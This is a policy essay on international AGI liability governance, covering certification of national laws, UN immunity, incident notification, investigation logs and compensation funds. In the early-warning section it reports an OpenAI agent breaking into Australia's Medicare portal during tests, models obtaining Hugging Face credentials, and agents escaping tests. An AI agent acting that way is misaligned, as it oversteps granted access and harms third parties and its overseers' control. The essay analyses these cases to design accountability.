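### The survey behind the idea

In late 2023 the Millennium Project, the think tank that Jerome Glenn runs, held a Real-Time Delphi on how to govern AGI. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer a series of questionnaires, each based on the results of the last. In the real-time version, participants can return as often as they like before the deadline, read other people's comments and edit their own. The Millennium Project's staff drew up the questions after consulting 55 AGI experts, and its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*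 (2024) gives the results.

The think tank recruited participants through its branches around the world and its other contacts. In total, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men, and only about 3% of participants came from Africa. The participants included Stuart Russell, but also many futurists and consultants and two science-fiction writers. Only two participants were listed as lawyers, although others may have had legal training.

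In one question, participants scored seven requirements that a UN agency might set before certifying a country's system for licensing non-military AGI. One was that the country clarify its liability laws for the actions of an AGI and that the agency's role be specified. Of those who rated it, 40% gave it 9 or 10 out of 10, which placed it sixth. Strong security came first with 59%, and a duty on users to keep a log came last with 33%.

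The other 60% did not necessarily oppose the idea, because a score of 8 counted the same as the lowest score. But even if all 229 people rated the item, only about 92 thought it very important. The item also combined two ideas, so a participant who wanted clear liability laws but no UN agency couldn't say so. It didn't specify whether the agency would write the laws, check them or hear claims. The report's summary is a little clearer. It lists national liability laws among the tasks for governments, along with licensing procedures that the agency would certify.

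Another question described a UN agency for AGI that would share some of its work with existing UN bodies and the World Trade Organization (WTO). Of the 184 people who answered, 85 (46%, though the report gives 47%) rated its likely effectiveness high or very high. About a quarter rated it low or very low. An AGI that emerged from many developers' work and had no owner scored 45%, so the panel hardly preferred a central agency to having none.

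Some participants objected that the UN could not enforce rules in sovereign countries, or that its institutions were too slow and bureaucratic. One said that AGI is much harder to inspect physically than land mines or nuclear weapons. Another expected AGI to come first from military research, which a scheme for non-military systems would miss. Compulsory registration might also drive developers into secrecy. These objections are more useful than the percentages. A Delphi study can gather ideas and reasons from people in many fields, but it can't measure what governments or the public want, because the organisers chose whom to invite and participants could read one another's comments.

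Later publications add little. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) gives the number of participants as 335. The publisher's description of Glenn's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) mentions 47 countries, which may count only the countries of people who answered. Neither description mentions liability.

### How certification could work

The survey left the mechanism open, but Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose one that could fill the gap. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. Applied to liability, the scheme would have four steps:

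1. A treaty sets minimum rules on liability, alongside rules on licensing.
2. Each member state writes the rules into its own law and gives a regulator the power to license developers.
3. The agency examines the law and the regulator, and either certifies the country or tells it what is missing.
4. Member states refuse imports of AI, and of goods made with AI, from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling them advanced chips.

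Trager and colleagues say little about liability beyond urging lawmakers to combine it with licensing and to penalise companies that break the standards for developing and releasing models.

One reason to certify countries rather than developers is that company secrets stay within the country. A government would be unlikely to welcome international inspectors who might pass a developer's methods to a rival. Liability law is also easier to inspect than a laboratory, because statutes and judgments are public.

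Finding out whether a law works is harder. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and is one of the models for the scheme, grades both a country's rules and their results. An AGI agency would also need to check how long courts take to decide a claim, whether insurers pay, and whether foreign victims get the same treatment as citizens. But few courts have decided AI cases, so the first certificates would be based mostly on the text of the law.

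The threat of losing market access works only if enough countries make it. Suppose country A's developers earn $40 billion a year abroad, and a stricter liability law would cost them $3 billion a year. If the countries that insist on a certificate provide 5% of those earnings, A's developers lose $2 billion a year when it stays out, so A has no commercial reason to join. At 10%, they lose $4 billion, and A would do better to change its law. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of certification, so that members would need to take political action to avoid enforcing the rules. They concede that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

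An import ban would also have to comply with trade law. A government can defend a ban on dangerous products fairly easily, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban on a product because its home country has weak compensation law. It could still argue that developers who don't expect to pay for accidents take less care.

Countries already recognise one another's testing laboratories and certification bodies through international networks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership of these networks when it scores countries on AI governance. But the networks vouch for the competence of the people doing the tests, and nobody yet vouches for a country's compensation law.

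### What the minimum rules would have to settle

The treaty would have to say who is liable, what victims must prove, which losses and defences count, and which courts hear the claims. It would also have to settle these points:

- **Systems and incidents.** A rule that applied only to "AGI" would let every developer argue that its system was something less. A list of dangerous uses, or a threshold of computing power, would be easier to apply.
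- **Evidence.** Developers would need to keep logs for a fixed period and give them to victims.
- **Money.** *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that insurance requirements as high as those for nuclear plants could exclude countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. If each country set its own limit, however, the victims' compensation would depend on where the developer was based.
- **Time limits.** Under the revised Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, victims generally have ten years to claim for property and thirty for injuries. An AI treaty could start the clock when the victim learns of the harm, since a break-in may stay hidden for months.

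The standard of liability would probably be the hardest to agree on. China's courts generally require fault, Vietnam makes operators of high-risk systems pay even if they were not at fault, and the EU bases liability on defects. If the treaty accepted all three standards, victims would learn very little from a certificate. If it required strict liability for developers, China and the United States would have to change their law. A better first version might leave the standard to each country and require insurance, disclosure of evidence, equal treatment of foreign victims and enforcement of judgments. The families in country C might still have to prove carelessness, but they would have the developer's records and a judgment that country A had to enforce.

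### What the International Atomic Energy Agency does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a much smaller role in nuclear liability. It is the depositary of several treaties, so it keeps the official texts and records which countries have joined, as IAEA's *Nuclear liability conventions* explains. In 2003 its director general set up an expert group, INLEX, which has 19 members according to IAEA's *International Expert Group on Nuclear Liability*. The group advises governments and helps them write their laws. It also completed explanations of the 1997 treaties, and IAEA (2020) describes these explanations as an authoritative interpretation. Morocco recently received help from the IAEA, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA supports Morocco's alignment with civil liability convention* reports.

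National courts, not the IAEA, judge victims' claims, and the IAEA doesn't certify liability laws. The nearest thing to certification is in the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*. A country that belongs to neither of the older nuclear conventions can join this one if its national law meets the standards in an annex. The country itself declares that its law complies, and no agency has to agree. Having an AGI agency check each country's law would therefore go further than governments have gone for nuclear power.

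An AGI agency could start with advisory work like the IAEA's, which requires no power over anyone. It could publish a model law and send experts to countries with few specialists of their own. Aviation offers a precedent for combining such help with inspection. After the UN's aviation agency audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, according to Trager and colleagues. But a country that prefers to protect its developers can ignore purely advisory work.

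### A framework convention with a liability protocol

Governments could also agree on general aims first and negotiate liability later. Like the UN expert panel in 2025, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework convention. It would have a protocol on safety, and an agency under that protocol would draft international liability rules and a recommended national law. The agency would also accredit national licensing bodies and monitor whether countries complied. A separate adjudicator would hear cases from countries without adequate liability laws, but the proposal does not specify whether victims or only governments could bring those cases.

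The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it is the only binding international treaty on AI, and it gives countries no duties specific to general-purpose models. The convention requires remedies for human rights violations, but it doesn't set out when a developer must compensate a stranger.

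*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, sets out the case for a broader framework convention. Rival governments can agree to general duties more easily than to detailed ones, and a single treaty may prevent competing blocs from forming around the United States and China. Negotiators can also leave the detailed rules until they understand the technology better.

The main objection is delay. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect 11 and 22 years after the climate convention they belong to. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an exception, taking effect four months after its parent convention. Liability protocols have a particularly poor record. The Basel Convention of 1989, on shipments of hazardous waste, left liability to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, and 25 years later it still had too few ratifications to take effect.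 A liability protocol on genetically modified organisms took effect in 2018, eight years after its adoption. It probably helped that this protocol lets countries rely largely on their own law.

Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid, with firm duties where governments already agree and a list of protocols that they must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. For liability, the convention could require insurance and equal access to courts, and leave the standard of liability and any caps to a protocol. Victims would then have some protection even if the protocol, like Basel's, did not enter into force.

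### What a certificate would do in court

The agency's certificate would confirm that a country's law and regulator met the minimum standard. It wouldn't show that a particular developer had tested a particular model, so it should not count as evidence of whether that developer was careless. After an accident, the developer would be more likely to rely on its licence from a certified regulator.

Two American cases show that the effect of official approval depends heavily on the wording of a statute. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst in his artery. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer under state law over the design, because the federal regulator had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. The following year, the court let Diana Levine keep her damages from a drug company after an injection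 led to the amputation of her arm. The same regulator had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not barred states from adding requirements for drugs.

Where the law doesn't specify the effect of complying with a safety rule, American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care that a jury can reject. A jury might do so because the rule is out of date or because the defendant knew of a danger that the regulator did not. The EU's product liability directive is stricter with manufacturers, allowing compliance as a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

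*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certification lowers a company's liability risk by showing that it follows recognised standards. This is true if liability depends on fault. Under strict liability, a licence does not affect whether the developer must pay, although the tests required to get it may prevent some accidents.

Suppose the developer in the blackout case had a licence, and the regulator had tested whether its model could hack but not how it traded electricity. If the licence were a complete defence, the victims would lose their claim on the developer's $10 billion because of tests that had nothing to do with the accident. If the licence were only evidence, a judge could ask what the regulator had examined, how long ago, and whether the developer had reported every warning.

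The treaty should therefore let a licence count as evidence only for the risks that the regulator assessed, and give no benefit to a developer that withheld results. Treating a licence as a complete defence would be reasonable only if victims had another source of compensation. American law, for example, protects vaccine makers from many lawsuits but compensates injured patients from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose.

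### Suing the agency

If a certified system fails, victims may want to sue whoever certified it. Courts sometimes allow such claims against private certifiers. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of a French firm that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV argued that the firm had deceived it too, but in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV had been negligent.

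A claim against an AGI agency would be weaker, because the agency would be less directly connected to the accident. Suppose the treaty requires each developer to have $5 billion of insurance on top of its other resources. Country A passes the law but never checks whether developers have bought the insurance, and the agency certifies A after reading only the statute. After the blackout, the victims receive $10 billion instead of the $15 billion they should have received. The agency's mistake has cost them at most $5 billion, and they would still have to show that A would have enforced the rule if the agency had refused the certificate. Even so, $5 billion is more than the UN's annual regular budget.

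The victims would probably never argue these points in court, because national courts generally cannot hear claims against the United Nations. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from all legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity. The immunity is meant to stop governments from using their courts to control the UN. In return, the convention obliges the UN to provide some other way of settling private disputes, such as claims for injury.

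The cholera epidemic in Haiti shows what can happen when the UN does not do this. In October 2010 sewage from a UN peacekeeping base contaminated a river system. The peacekeepers had come from Nepal, where there had been a recent outbreak. Cholera killed about 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill. In 2011 lawyers for some 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation. The UN refused in 2013, saying that considering the claims would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

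The victims then sued in New York. They argued that the UN had broken its promise to provide another remedy and so had lost its immunity. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2015, and an appeal court agreed in August 2016, because the convention doesn't make immunity depend on keeping that promise. In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and governments gave only a small part of the money.

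An AGI agency inside the UN could respond to the blackout victims in much the same way. It could call its decision to certify country A a policy judgment and refuse to consider their claims, and no national court could overrule it. Some protection is justified, since a hostile government could otherwise use its courts to punish the agency for refusing a certificate. But the agency would be asking the public to rely on its judgment without having to compensate people harmed by its mistakes.

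### Alternatives to full immunity

The treaty could waive the agency's immunity for careless certification, up to a fixed limit that the member states would have to insure. Without a limit, the agency might refuse any certificate that carried a risk, or its members might stop funding it. A limit of $100 million would do little for the blackout victims, but it would give the agency's managers a reason to check more than a statute's text.

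An independent tribunal could also hear complaints against the agency. It would have to exist before the agency issued its first certificate. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but the UN never set one up, either there or for any other peacekeeping mission with a similar agreement.

Governments could also create the agency outside the UN. Trager and colleagues consider an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private bodies, although their concern is rivalry between powerful states rather than immunity. National law often gives such bodies less immunity than the UN. In 2019, for example, the US Supreme Court held that the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, has only the same immunity in American courts as a foreign government, so it can face some claims over commercial activity. Indian villagers had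 sued the corporation over a power plant it financed. They won that ruling but later lost their case because the conduct they complained of had taken place mainly in India.

Private inspectors could do the detailed work, as they do for ships. In 2006 a ferry sailing under Panama's flag sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and relatives sued the Italian companies that had certified it on Panama's behalf, and the companies claimed Panama's immunity. The EU's top court ruled in 2020 that immunity did not prevent an Italian court from hearing the case unless the companies had been exercising the powers of a state. If an AGI agency relied on private inspectors, the treaty could require them to have insurance and to accept claims in the victims' courts. The agency could keep its own immunity for the final decision on each country.

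## An agency that investigates incidents and compensates victims

An agency could certify national laws before an accident. After one, it could also pass on warnings, find out what happened and compensate victims. Governments have given each of these three jobs to international bodies in other fields, but they have been much more willing to share warnings than to provide money.

### Early warning

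When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification that September, and it took effect a month later.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country to notify other states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, if a release of radiation from a plant under its jurisdiction may cross a border and affect their safety. This applies to private companies' plants as well as the country's own. The first notice need contain only what the country knows at the time, and the country adds to it later. Every member must have a contact point available around the clock.

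Australia had no such treaty to rely on when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal, and it received no warning for 84 days. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. The company was therefore unaware of the breach for the first 54 days, then did not warn Australia for another 30. A duty to notify at once would have shortened the delay by 30 days at most. Shortening it further would have required OpenAI to monitor its tests more closely as they ran.

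OpenAI held back its warning while it checked the facts, but Information Age reports that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, now thinks it is better to inform victims "even with partial information". The nuclear convention requires this. OpenAI's reporting framework, published six days after the company emailed Australia, puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The security reasons for delaying publication don't justify a delay in telling the victim.

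The Australian government also lost time. According to Information Age's timeline of released government records, Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal five days after OpenAI's email. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach only after nine days. A contact point like the nuclear one would have removed much of this delay.

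The weakness the agent had found let outsiders run commands on the server without a password. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, Services Australia could have begun repairing it about four weeks sooner and officials could have started checking other government websites earlier, though this would not have stopped the agent from copying data. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the officials' investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

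A prompt warning might have helped others more. The agent entered the portal 22 days before OpenAI's models obtained credentials for Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the first break-in that day and reported it, a regulator could have asked the company to stop similar tests.

An AI convention would need to modify the nuclear model. The nuclear treaty makes states responsible for notification, so an American authority would have had to learn of the breach before it could tell Australia. Requiring developers to notify the victim and the agency at the same time would be quicker. The AI convention would also need a threshold for reports, because OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. It could require developers to report incidents within a day if they caused physical harm or gave an agent control of someone else's system, and to report lesser ones monthly.

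Costa Rica made a related proposal at the Global Dialogue in July 2026. Its representative, who co-chaired the session on safe AI, called for "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. This would include shared terms, comparable categories of risk, and incident reports that different countries' systems can exchange. It would help an agency compare incidents, but the proposal does not include compensation for victims.

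### How logs can settle causation

In the blackout case, investigators would need three sets of records. The developer's log would show the agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions. The trading firm's records would show which trades reached the market, and the grid operator's would show when each line or power station failed. If the agent cancelled a large purchase of reserve power 20 seconds before the first failure, the timing would suggest a link. Engineers could then simulate the grid that evening without the agent's trades. If the simulation showed no blackout, the trades were a cause, even if a badly maintained line was another.

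One party's records are often not enough to trace an incident, as Hugging Face found when it could not identify its intruder. An agency with a right to both companies' logs could have matched them without waiting for either to come forward.

The agency could not search all the data itself. OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age, and a full year of this would cost over $180 million. The agency would have to make the developer search, then check samples of the results itself. Its most useful power might be to order every company involved, on the first day, to preserve its records, an order that would cost little.

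Some participants in the Millennium Project's survey compared such logs to an aircraft's flight recorder. One pointed out that the causes of crashes were much harder to determine before aircraft carried recorders. Another called requiring users to keep logs "an open door for privacy violations". Companies could address much of this objection by keeping the logs themselves and disclosing them only after a serious incident. The agency would hold just a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that would show if the log was later altered.

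An agency may still have to investigate a government that refuses to cooperate. In 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk and arrested a journalist on board. The UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), investigated but at first could not determine who was responsible. It blamed Belarusian officials only after an air traffic controller who had left the country gave evidence. An AGI agency could not count on finding such a witness, so its treaty should allow it to draw conclusions against a government or company that withholds logs.

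### Safety investigations and blame

Under ICAO's rules, the sole purpose of investigating an air accident is to prevent another one, not to apportion blame or liability. Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit mistakes if their words will not be used against them in court. But victims want to use the official report in court, because it may be the best evidence they will get.

Countries resolve this conflict differently. An American statute keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages trials, although the parties can use its investigators' factual findings. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal allowed the family of a passenger killed in a biplane crash to rely on the official report into the crash, and left the judge to decide how much weight to give it.

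The American distinction would suit AI quite well. The argument for secrecy is that it encourages people to speak freely, but much of the evidence about an AI agent is a machine's record of what it did, made before anyone knew there would be an accident. A court should be able to use the logs, the sequence of events and the results of any simulation. Interviews with staff and the investigators' opinions about what the developer should have done could stay out of court. Victims could still obtain the company's internal messages through ordinary disclosure.

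Developers might respond by recording less. To prevent this, the treaty could require certain logs and presume causation against a company that failed to keep them.

The conflict would also be smaller under strict liability or a no-fault fund. To be paid, the families would need the investigators to establish only that the agent caused the blackout, not that the developer had been careless. Under fault liability, any sentence in the report could be worth billions of dollars to someone, and the companies' lawyers would treat the investigation as the first stage of the trial.

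The investigators should also be independent of the officials who certify countries, since an accident may reveal that those officials made a mistake. In 1974 the US Congress separated its transport accident investigators from the Department of Transportation for much the same reason.

### The Gulf War compensation commission

The United Nations has run one very large compensation scheme. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and a coalition drove it out, the Security Council declared Iraq liable for the direct losses and in 1991 set up the UN Compensation Commission to value the claims. Nearly 100 governments filed claims for their citizens, companies and themselves, according to the Commission's *The Claims*. UN agencies filed for people who had no government to do so. The Commission received about 2.69 million claims for $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion on 1.5 million of them, or about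 15 cents for each dollar claimed.

It could handle so many claims because it asked for less proof when the sums were small:

| Category | Claims | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| A | People who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait, for a fixed sum of a few thousand dollars | Simple evidence of when they left |
| B | Serious injury or a death in the family, also for a fixed sum | Simple evidence of the injury or death and its date |
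| C | Individuals' losses of up to $100,000 | The reasonable minimum for the circumstances |
| D | Individuals' losses above $100,000 | Documents showing the cause and amount |
| E | Companies' losses | The same as D |
| F | Losses of governments and international organisations, including environmental damage | The same as D |

The Commission's staff used computers to check category A claims against travel records and assessed many category C claims by sampling. These methods inevitably produced some wrong awards, but individual hearings for over a million people would have taken decades.

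The UN Compensation Commission also paid individuals with small claims first. According to its *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanisms*, it finished paying ordinary A and C claims in September 2000 and only then began to pay large claimants more than $100,000 each. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation for lost oil production and sales. The Commission made its final payment, of about $629 million, on 13 January 2022 (UN Compensation Commission, 2022).

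The money came from Iraq's oil exports, according to UN News' *UN panel pays out over $1 billion in reparations for Iraq's invasion*. Iraq gave up 30% of the proceeds at first. The share was 3% near the end, according to The New Arab's *UN panel pays $600M to Kuwait oil firm for invasion by Iraq*.

An AGI agency could copy the categories and the order of payment, but it would lack the Commission's two main advantages. The Security Council had already decided who was liable, whereas after a blackout someone would first have to establish that an AI agent was responsible. The Council could also make a defeated country pay, but the United States and China could each veto a demand that they pay. An AI fund should give companies more opportunity to contest claims than Iraq had, since companies facing bills of billions of dollars would be entitled to a proper hearing.

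### Who would finance a fund

The agency could charge countries or their developers according to computing power. The Costa Rican co-chair told the Global Dialogue that in 2025 the United States held roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. With those shares, a $3 billion fund would collect $2.25 billion from the United States, $450 million from China and $300 million from all other countries. The charges would roughly match where the risk comes from, but 90% of the money would depend on two countries that could refuse to join.

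The alternative is a levy on businesses that use AI, like the levy on companies that receive oil. Suppose businesses in the member countries spend $100 billion a year on AI services. A 1% levy would raise $1 billion a year and fill the fund in three years, even if no developer's home country took part. But the potential victims' economies would be paying for their own protection, and developers would have little reason to be more careful. The fund could give them more reason by charging more for the use of riskier models and by suing developers to recover what it had paid.

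### Paying victims or only informing courts

An agency that only informed national courts would be cheaper and easier for governments to accept. It could publish its findings without having to protect a compensation budget. But victims would still need a court, a favourable law and a way to collect the money. With a 70% chance at each of four steps, the blackout families' claim was worth $2.4 billion on average. If the agency's report raised their chance of proving the case to 90%, the overall chance would rise to 31% and the average value to $3.1 billion. That gain is large compared with the cost of an investigation, but most such claims would still fail.

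An agency that pays compensation could help people within weeks, and could compensate victims of an AI agent whose owner can't be traced. Paying compensation also creates the agency's main risks. If its fund was nearly empty, the agency would be tempted to conclude that AI had not caused an accident. The fund's largest contributors would press for low awards, and claimants would have an incentive to exaggerate. Having separate bodies investigate and pay would reduce these pressures, provided that the paying body had to accept the investigators' factual findings.

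One participant in the Millennium Project's survey suggested an "international review court with powers to sanction or seek compensation" for the most damaging violations, but did not explain who could bring a case. Courts normally order compensation rather than seek it, so the participant may have meant something closer to a prosecutor that sues for victims. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, makes accountability one of the two aims of a global regime and looks to existing bodies for models of how to handle complaints and enforcement.

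A review court would be most useful for disputes that a fund could not settle, such as whether a developer must reimburse the fund. The families should not have to go through the court before receiving any compensation. If a developer's home country did not enforce the court's judgments, the court would face the same problem as a judge in country C.

### Whether governments would agree

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Only 12 countries have joined the convention that created an international fund for nuclear victims. A government gives up little by sharing warnings and benefits from receiving them when an accident happens elsewhere, while joining a fund means paying to compensate foreigners.

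The United States and China, the two main AI producers, both seem unlikely to accept an agency that compensates victims. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. China has been more favourable to new institutions and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but a forum for cooperation would not expose Chinese developers to foreign claims. Neither country endorsed Finland and Norway's call for an international institution.

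Both have understandable reasons to stay out, since their companies would probably pay most of the claims and foreign investigators might learn developers' secrets. Investigators could reduce the risk to secrets by examining logs on the developer's premises and taking away only what the case required.

Countries without large developers would gain more. Many poorer countries would have even less chance than Australia of discovering or investigating an incident alone, so a shared team of investigators would help them more than a right to sue in California. The Costa Rican co-chair said 118 countries were not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy.

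However, the producing countries could also be victims. Hugging Face is based in New York, and a Chinese model could harm an American hospital. Both countries therefore have a reason to join a notification system, if not a fund.

A coalition without either country could still share reports, pool investigators and finance a fund through a levy on users. It could also make developers agree to preserve and disclose logs as a condition of selling to businesses in member countries. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Agents that escaped from tests outside the coalition would remain a problem, unless the developer also wanted to sell in member countries.

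### Military systems

All these plans would probably leave out military AI, as the UN's existing AI bodies do. One survey participant wondered how a civilian agency could control the spread of AGI among armed forces, and another suggested a parallel programme under the Security Council.

The early notification treaty has a similar gap. It covers reactors "wherever located", which includes those on warships, but it leaves countries free to decide whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon. A government could exploit a military exemption for AI by declaring after an accident that the system had belonged to its army.

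A treaty could let governments keep military logs secret but make them pay if the other evidence pointed to their system. International law has some precedent for this. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on inferences because Albania controlled the evidence. States have also paid without admitting liability. In 1988 an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Eight years later the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed. A treaty could make such payments quicker and less dependent on diplomacy, but the countries with the most advanced military AI would have to agree to it.

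### The blackout case from the first warning to payment

Suppose countries A, B and C have joined a treaty with a notification system, independent investigators and a $3 billion fund. Within a day of the blackout, the trading firm sees that its agent made unusual trades and reports this to the agency and to country C. The agency warns 40 other firms that use the same model in electricity markets, and they switch it off. This warning is perhaps the most valuable thing the agency does, since a second blackout could cost as much as the first.

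The agency also orders the developer, the firm and the grid operator to preserve their logs. Its investigators match the records, simulate the grid without the agent's trades and publish their factual findings six months later. They conclude that the trades caused the blackout, although the grid's protective equipment also responded too slowly. They send safety recommendations to regulators separately.

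The fund immediately pays the worst-affected families $50,000 for each of the 120 deaths, without waiting for the report. These payments total only $6 million, and the fund will bear the cost if the agent turns out not to be responsible. After the report, it pays small household claims in fixed sums, then examines serious injuries and larger losses individually. By the end, it has spent its $3 billion on deaths, injuries and damage to homes.

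Businesses and public bodies have lost the other $27 billion and must claim against the developer, which has $10 billion. What they receive depends on whether the fund competes with them:

| The fund's claim on the developer | Deaths, injuries and homes | Businesses and public bodies | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes first | $3 billion | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| Comes last | $3 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |

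If the fund recovers its $3 billion first, victims as a group receive no more than the developer could have paid, although the families receive their money much sooner and more reliably. If the fund waits until everyone else has been paid, it adds $3 billion to the total but recovers nothing, and the levy must refill it.

If A had stayed out of the treaty, the investigators could still use the trading firm's records and the grid operator's data. These would probably be enough to show that the agent's trades caused the blackout, so the fund could pay the families. But without the developer's records, nobody could show whether the developer had known its agents took such risks. The businesses would have to take their negligence claims to A's courts and ask a judge to order disclosure.
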